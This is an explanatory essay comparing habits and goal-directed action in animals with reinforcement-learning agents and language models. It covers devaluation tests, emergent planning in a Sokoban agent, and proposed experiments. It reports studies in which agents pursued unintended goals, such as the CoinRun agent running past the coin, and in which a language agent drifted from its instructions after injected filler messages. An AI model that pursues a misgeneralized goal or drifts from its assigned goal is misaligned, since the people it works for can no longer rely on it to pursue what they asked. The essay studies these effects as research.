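An agent can go left or right from its starting point. Left leads to A and then to X, which is worth 10. Right leads to B and then to Y, which is worth 4. After training, the agent goes left. The experimenter then lowers X's worth to 0. Later, they restore it to 10 but swap the routes, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. The agent learns about each change by starting from A or B, so it never experiences the new result of going left or right. After either change, it should go right.

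A model-free learner with stored values remembers that left was worth 10 and right was worth 4. A planner works through each route step by step. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe an intermediate method called the successor representation, in which the agent stores predictions of which states it will visit later. It combines these predictions with what each state is worth now:

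value of an action = sum of (expected visits to each state × current worth of that state)

Visits in the distant future usually count for less, but this example counts all visits equally. The agent predicts one visit to X if it goes left and one visit to Y if it goes right.

| Learner | After training | X falls to 0 | X is restored and the routes swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Left 10, right 4: goes left | Left 10, right 4: goes left | Left 10, right 4: goes left |
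| Successor representation | Left 10, right 4: goes left | Left 0, right 4: goes right | Left 10, right 4: goes left |
| Planner | Left 10, right 4: goes left | Left 0, right 4: goes right | Left 4, right 10: goes right |

Lowering the worth of X is a devaluation test, and the successor representation passes it, as the planner does. When the routes swap, however, it makes the same mistake as a learner that uses stored values. Calling a learner "insensitive to outcomes" is therefore incomplete without saying what changed. The successor-representation learner's choice is a habit if goal-directed action must respond to both kinds of change, but not if a habit must fail both tests.

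Carvalho and colleagues point out that the classic devaluation experiments changed only the value of an outcome, so a rat that passed might have relied on stored predictions without planning. Contingency degradation doesn't easily settle whether the rat planned, because it keeps pressing while the free pellets arrive and so can correct its stored predictions from experience.

In a test much like the example, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) taught people two sequences, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then swapped either the rewards or the routes to them, without showing the first step of either sequence again. People adapted to both changes but did better when the rewards had changed. They might have learned more slowly about routes than about rewards, so the experimenters ran another version in which people's own choices determined what they saw. Someone who has learned to avoid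 a poor state has few stored predictions of visiting it, and should tend to overlook it if it becomes valuable. People did have trouble with this, although only the rewards had changed. The results suggest that people combine planning with stored predictions.

A learner that relies on stored values can still adapt to both changes if it replays its memories. After finding that A now leads to something worthless, it can replay an old memory of going left to A and lower its value for going left. Many AI agents replay experience this way during training, so the label "model-free" is not enough to predict how an agent will do on the test.

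### A model-free agent that plans

"Model-free" describes how engineers train an agent, not what the agent learns to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent trained on 250 million moves without being given a model of the game.

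Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for each of these in turn:

1. They trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's activity, whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board.
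2. They watched these predictions change as the network ran. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that would not have worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans became more accurate.
3. They altered the network's activity so that it represented a longer route as the plan. The agent then walked the longer way in 90 to 99% of test levels, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed a box the longer way in 56 to 81%. Random alterations of similar size did this much less often.

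The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is the weakest because it comes mainly from examples of plans that changed. The evidence that its plans affect its behaviour is much stronger. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

A policy can therefore come from model-free training without being habitual. But planning does not guarantee sensitivity to value. This agent could adjust its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which suggests that it meets something like the belief condition for goal-directed action. Bush and colleagues did not test what it would do if one of the targets stopped being worth reaching. The agent would presumably keep planning routes to that target, because nothing on the board would show that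 its value had changed.

### Policies with no information about value

Suppose an engineer trains a policy to play a game, freezes it so that it can't learn further, and then decides that points no longer count. The policy still receives the same images of the screen, so it chooses the same actions with the same probabilities. It is therefore bound to fail the devaluation test, whether it trained for ten minutes or ten weeks.

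The overtrained rat's failure is more interesting because the rat has learned that the pellets are disgusting, and this knowledge could have affected its pressing. A comparable test of a policy has to give it information about the outcome's value, and the experimenter needs evidence that the policy can use that information. An engineer could supply it as an extra input, such as a description of the current goal, or through further training that doesn't involve the action being tested.

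In *Habits and goals in synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system that can act with or without a goal. It chooses actions using a variable they call an "intention", which the same network turns into movements in both cases. Without a goal, the system draws its intention at random from a fixed distribution. With a goal, it searches for an intention that it predicts will lead to the observation set as its goal. Han and colleagues call the behaviour without a goal habitual, but this behaviour doesn't show insensitivity to a goal, because the system hasn't been given one. The system would resemble the overtrained rat more closely if it received a goal and, after long training, stopped responding to it.

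A language model working as an agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, so an experimenter can devalue an outcome in one sentence. If an agent is writing a report and is told that nobody needs it any more, continuing to write would be a failure to use that information. The test is better if the prompt mentions only that the client has cancelled the project, so that the agent has to work out that the report is now pointless. An agent that stops after being told to stop may only be following an instruction.

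### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provide a harder case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

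This is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation. The coin is still worth 10 points, but running to the end no longer reliably earns those points. The agent can see the coin's new position on the screen, although nothing in training required it to use that information. Running to the end looks like a habit under the outcome definition, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a different goal. This is the hidden-goal objection from psychology, except that here it is the researchers' main interpretation.

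Several findings suggest that the behaviour is a simple tendency to go right. When researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, a second network used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimated reward should have stopped there. The coin had no noticeable effect on these estimates. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that an agent trained on CoinRun doesn't represent the coin at all. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. That agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent, and better survival could explain the small difference.

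A policy that doesn't represent the coin fits the S-R account well, but it could still represent another outcome, such as reaching the end of the level.

One way to tell a goal from a response is to see whether the agent can get to the same place by a different route. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues helps here, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner. The mazes varied, so the same moves would not have worked every time, and simply going up and right would often have led to a dead end. "Getting to the corner" therefore describes this agent better than any particular response does. The goal and the response are harder to tell apart in CoinRun, where the way forward is nearly always to the right. A level that required a long detour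 to the left would be a better test.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal method that tests whether an agent's path is better predicted by assuming that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule for what to do in each position. In a simple grid, the estimated probability of pursuing a reward was 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started somewhere new. They did not apply the method to CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The result also depends on how plausible each goal and each rule is to begin with. A rule such as "go right and jump over obstacles" might explain the CoinRun agent rather well.

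In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening a chest. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. This is the closest of these experiments to devaluation, because the surplus keys were worthless and the screen showed how many chests there were. But the agent had never had surplus keys in training, so it may not have learned that a key's value depends on there being a chest to open. If so, it lacked the relevant knowledge, rather than having it and not using it.

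Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much less likely to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Varied experience also kept behaviour sensitive to its outcome in the rats that worked on two levers for two foods. The causes may be quite different, though, because the varied levels directly rewarded the agent for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

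More recent work suggests that agents can learn preferences that resemble both goals and habits. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to pursue objects with certain features and were then trained on a second goal. Their preferences among unfamiliar objects were coherent, which supports describing those preferences as goals. But features from the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even when they were no longer part of the objective. Such a persistent preference is somewhat like a habit, although it is an attraction to a kind of object and not a particular response to a cue.

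### Language models and their stated goals

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" in a different sense from the rat experimenters. They ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

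For example, a model might have to measure some blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Suppose random choices would give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model's measuring skills, tested separately, are good enough to build a 17 cm tower. If it builds a 16 cm tower, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them measured blocks less often when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it then measured each one only once.

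A model that acted at random would score 0, so a low score isn't evidence of habit. A habitual policy could also score 1, if it had learned one fixed routine for building towers and the routine worked. Everitt and colleagues notice a related problem with another of their measures, which counts how many measurements a model takes before it stops. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect either persistence towards a goal or repetition.

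One of Everitt and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter, so it needn't bother. The model performed worse with the discouraging prompt, especially with five blocks. If this prompt counts as lowering the value of the outcome, the model's behaviour was at least partly sensitive to that value. But the prompt also suggested making less effort, and the model may have been following that suggestion. The experiment also tested only the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

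In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When it had to fetch a key to unlock a door, it always succeeded.

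The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors did, so the model had enough information to tell that the key was useless. It still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random mistake would do the same. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67% of attempts.

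Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that it doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. On that reading, the key works like the junction that prompts the driver to turn towards the office. But the experiment doesn't establish that collecting the key is a habit, because nobody varied how often keys appeared in training, and the model might have collected the key in case it proved useful.

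They also used a classifier to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activity before it reasoned about its move. About 75% of the squares were correct. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average would have been correct on the reconstructed map. So the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map, much as Garrett and colleagues' simulated rat pressed for pellets because it had an outdated expectation. This evidence is weaker than the Sokoban study's, because the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, and altering the model's activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

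Another experiment shows how repetition can affect a language model without any reward. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether an agent would follow its instructions after its earlier messages had been filled with meaningless strings. The more of these messages there were, the further the agent strayed from its goal. The researchers think it was matching the pattern of its apparent past behaviour. This resembles the model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in which doing something makes an animal more likely to do it again, regardless of reward.

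But these effects come from text the model is currently reading. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes states that disappear in a new conversation from lasting ones, which training has built into the model's weights. A tendency that disappears in a new conversation is more like the influence of the most recent trials that Giesen and colleagues found in people than like a habit in the everyday sense.

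### Cues, computation and chunks

The other definitions of habit are no easier to apply. Every policy maps inputs to actions, so in a weak sense its every action is a response to a cue. The cue definition can distinguish habits from other actions only if it includes a condition on how the input leads to the action, such as that the network selects the action without using any prediction of its outcome. The Sokoban agent's moves would then not count as habits, because its plans affect them.

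Some engineers deliberately build in the cue-response link. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 571 everyday habits, each paired with a cue, from psychological studies and datasets to make simulated people behave more naturally. Each simulated person has some of these habits, each with a strength between 0 and 1. When something in the scene is similar enough to a cue, the system retrieves a matching action. It compares this action with others that a language model has proposed for the current goal, weighing habit strength against value for the goal much as the model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig does.

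Stress, tiredness and mental load raise w, the weight on habit. Suppose a simulated woman has to leave for the station but sees her coffee machine. Making coffee has a habit strength of 0.8 and a value for her goal of 0.2. Leaving has no habit strength and a value of 0.8. When she is calm, w is 0.3, so the drive to make coffee is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 and the drive to leave is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and she leaves. When stress raises w to 0.58, the drive to make coffee rises to about 0.55 and the drive to leave falls to about 0.34, so she makes coffee.

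These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates one advantage of an artificial system. Researchers need careful tests to find out whether a person has a habit that appears only under stress. In this system, anyone can look up the coffee habit in memory, even while the woman is calmly walking out of the door. The example cannot show whether trained policies develop such habits by themselves, because Bao and colleagues put the habits into the system.

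Automaticity has no obvious equivalent in a policy, since it is unclear what it would mean for a game-playing network to act unintentionally or without awareness. Efficiency is a more promising criterion, because an automatic decision might be one that takes little computation. But many networks do the same number of calculations for every decision, however much they have trained, so by this measure all their decisions are equally automatic.

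The measure works better for agents that can take more or less time to think. One could call a decision automatic if extra computation does not improve it. By that standard, the Sokoban agent became less automatic with training, at least early on. Bush and colleagues tested it at intervals over its first 50 million moves and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time as its internal plans developed. People usually become more automatic with practice. Hardwick's experiment, in which people had to respond quickly, could be adapted for a language model that reasons before it answers. A researcher could train the model on one rule, change the rule, then limit the model's reasoning and see whether the old answers came back.

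The chunk definition seems to fit many robot policies well. These policies use action chunking, which means that they produce a series of movements from a single camera image. Suppose a policy produces eight movements, the robot makes ten a second, and it completes all eight before the policy uses another image. If someone moves a cup after the second movement, the robot will keep reaching for the cup's old position for another 0.6 seconds. This is the kind of open-loop control that Dezfouli and Balleine describe, and it produces the same sort of error.

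In their theory, though, an animal joins actions because it has learned that one nearly always follows another. Engineers choose the length of a robot's chunks before it has practised anything, and the policy may never produce the same eight movements twice. If running several actions as a unit were enough for a habit, the robot's first attempt at a new task would already be habitual. The definition would also need to require that the robot learned the sequence through repetition.

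### How to run the rat experiment on a model

Published devaluation tests on trained models are hard to find, but one that follows the rat experiment looks feasible:

1. Make identical copies of a language model and train them on a task in which one tool earns one kind of token and a second tool earns another. Give some copies much more training than others.
2. In a separate conversation, with neither tool available, let each copy discover that one kind of token has become worthless. Save what it learns, either through further training or as a note that it will read later.
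3. Offer both kinds of token without the tools, to check that the copy now prefers the one that has kept its value.
4. Freeze the copies and bring back the tools, but don't show what they earn. Count how often each copy uses each tool.

If lightly trained copies switch tools and heavily trained copies do not, the result will match the classic finding in rats. Freezing the copies serves the same purpose as an extinction test, but it isn't quite enough, because a language model can also pick up patterns from its own earlier actions in a conversation. Each choice should therefore take place in a new conversation that contains only the task and the saved note. The researcher could also test sensitivity to contingency by keeping both tokens valuable and swapping which tool earns which.

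In human experiments, people with strong habits may differ from other people in many other ways. Using identical copies of a model avoids this problem, but language models introduce another because their training text includes writing about psychology. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None had ruled out that the machine was reproducing descriptions of people from its training text. Similarly, a model trained on accounts of overtrained rats might keep using a tool because the rats in those accounts usually persist in a trained action.

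The proposed check is to have a copy without the training read the training history. If this copy also keeps using the tool for the worthless token, the experiment cannot distinguish the effects of practice from the effects of reading about it. If the copy switches tools, practice has probably done something that reading did not, provided the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks. An agent that learned only by trial and error, with no text, would avoid this problem, but it would need an input indicating what each token was worth.

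If the heavily trained copies did persist, a critic could still propose that they had another goal, such as finishing the task in the usual way. A researcher could then look for a representation of the token inside the model at the moment of choice and try to remove it. If the copy kept choosing the same tool, an expectation of that token would probably not be the cause. The Sokoban experiments show that such interventions can work in a small network, but Arghal and colleagues found that in a language model, even a representation that researchers can read may be hard to change in a way that affects the model's behavior.
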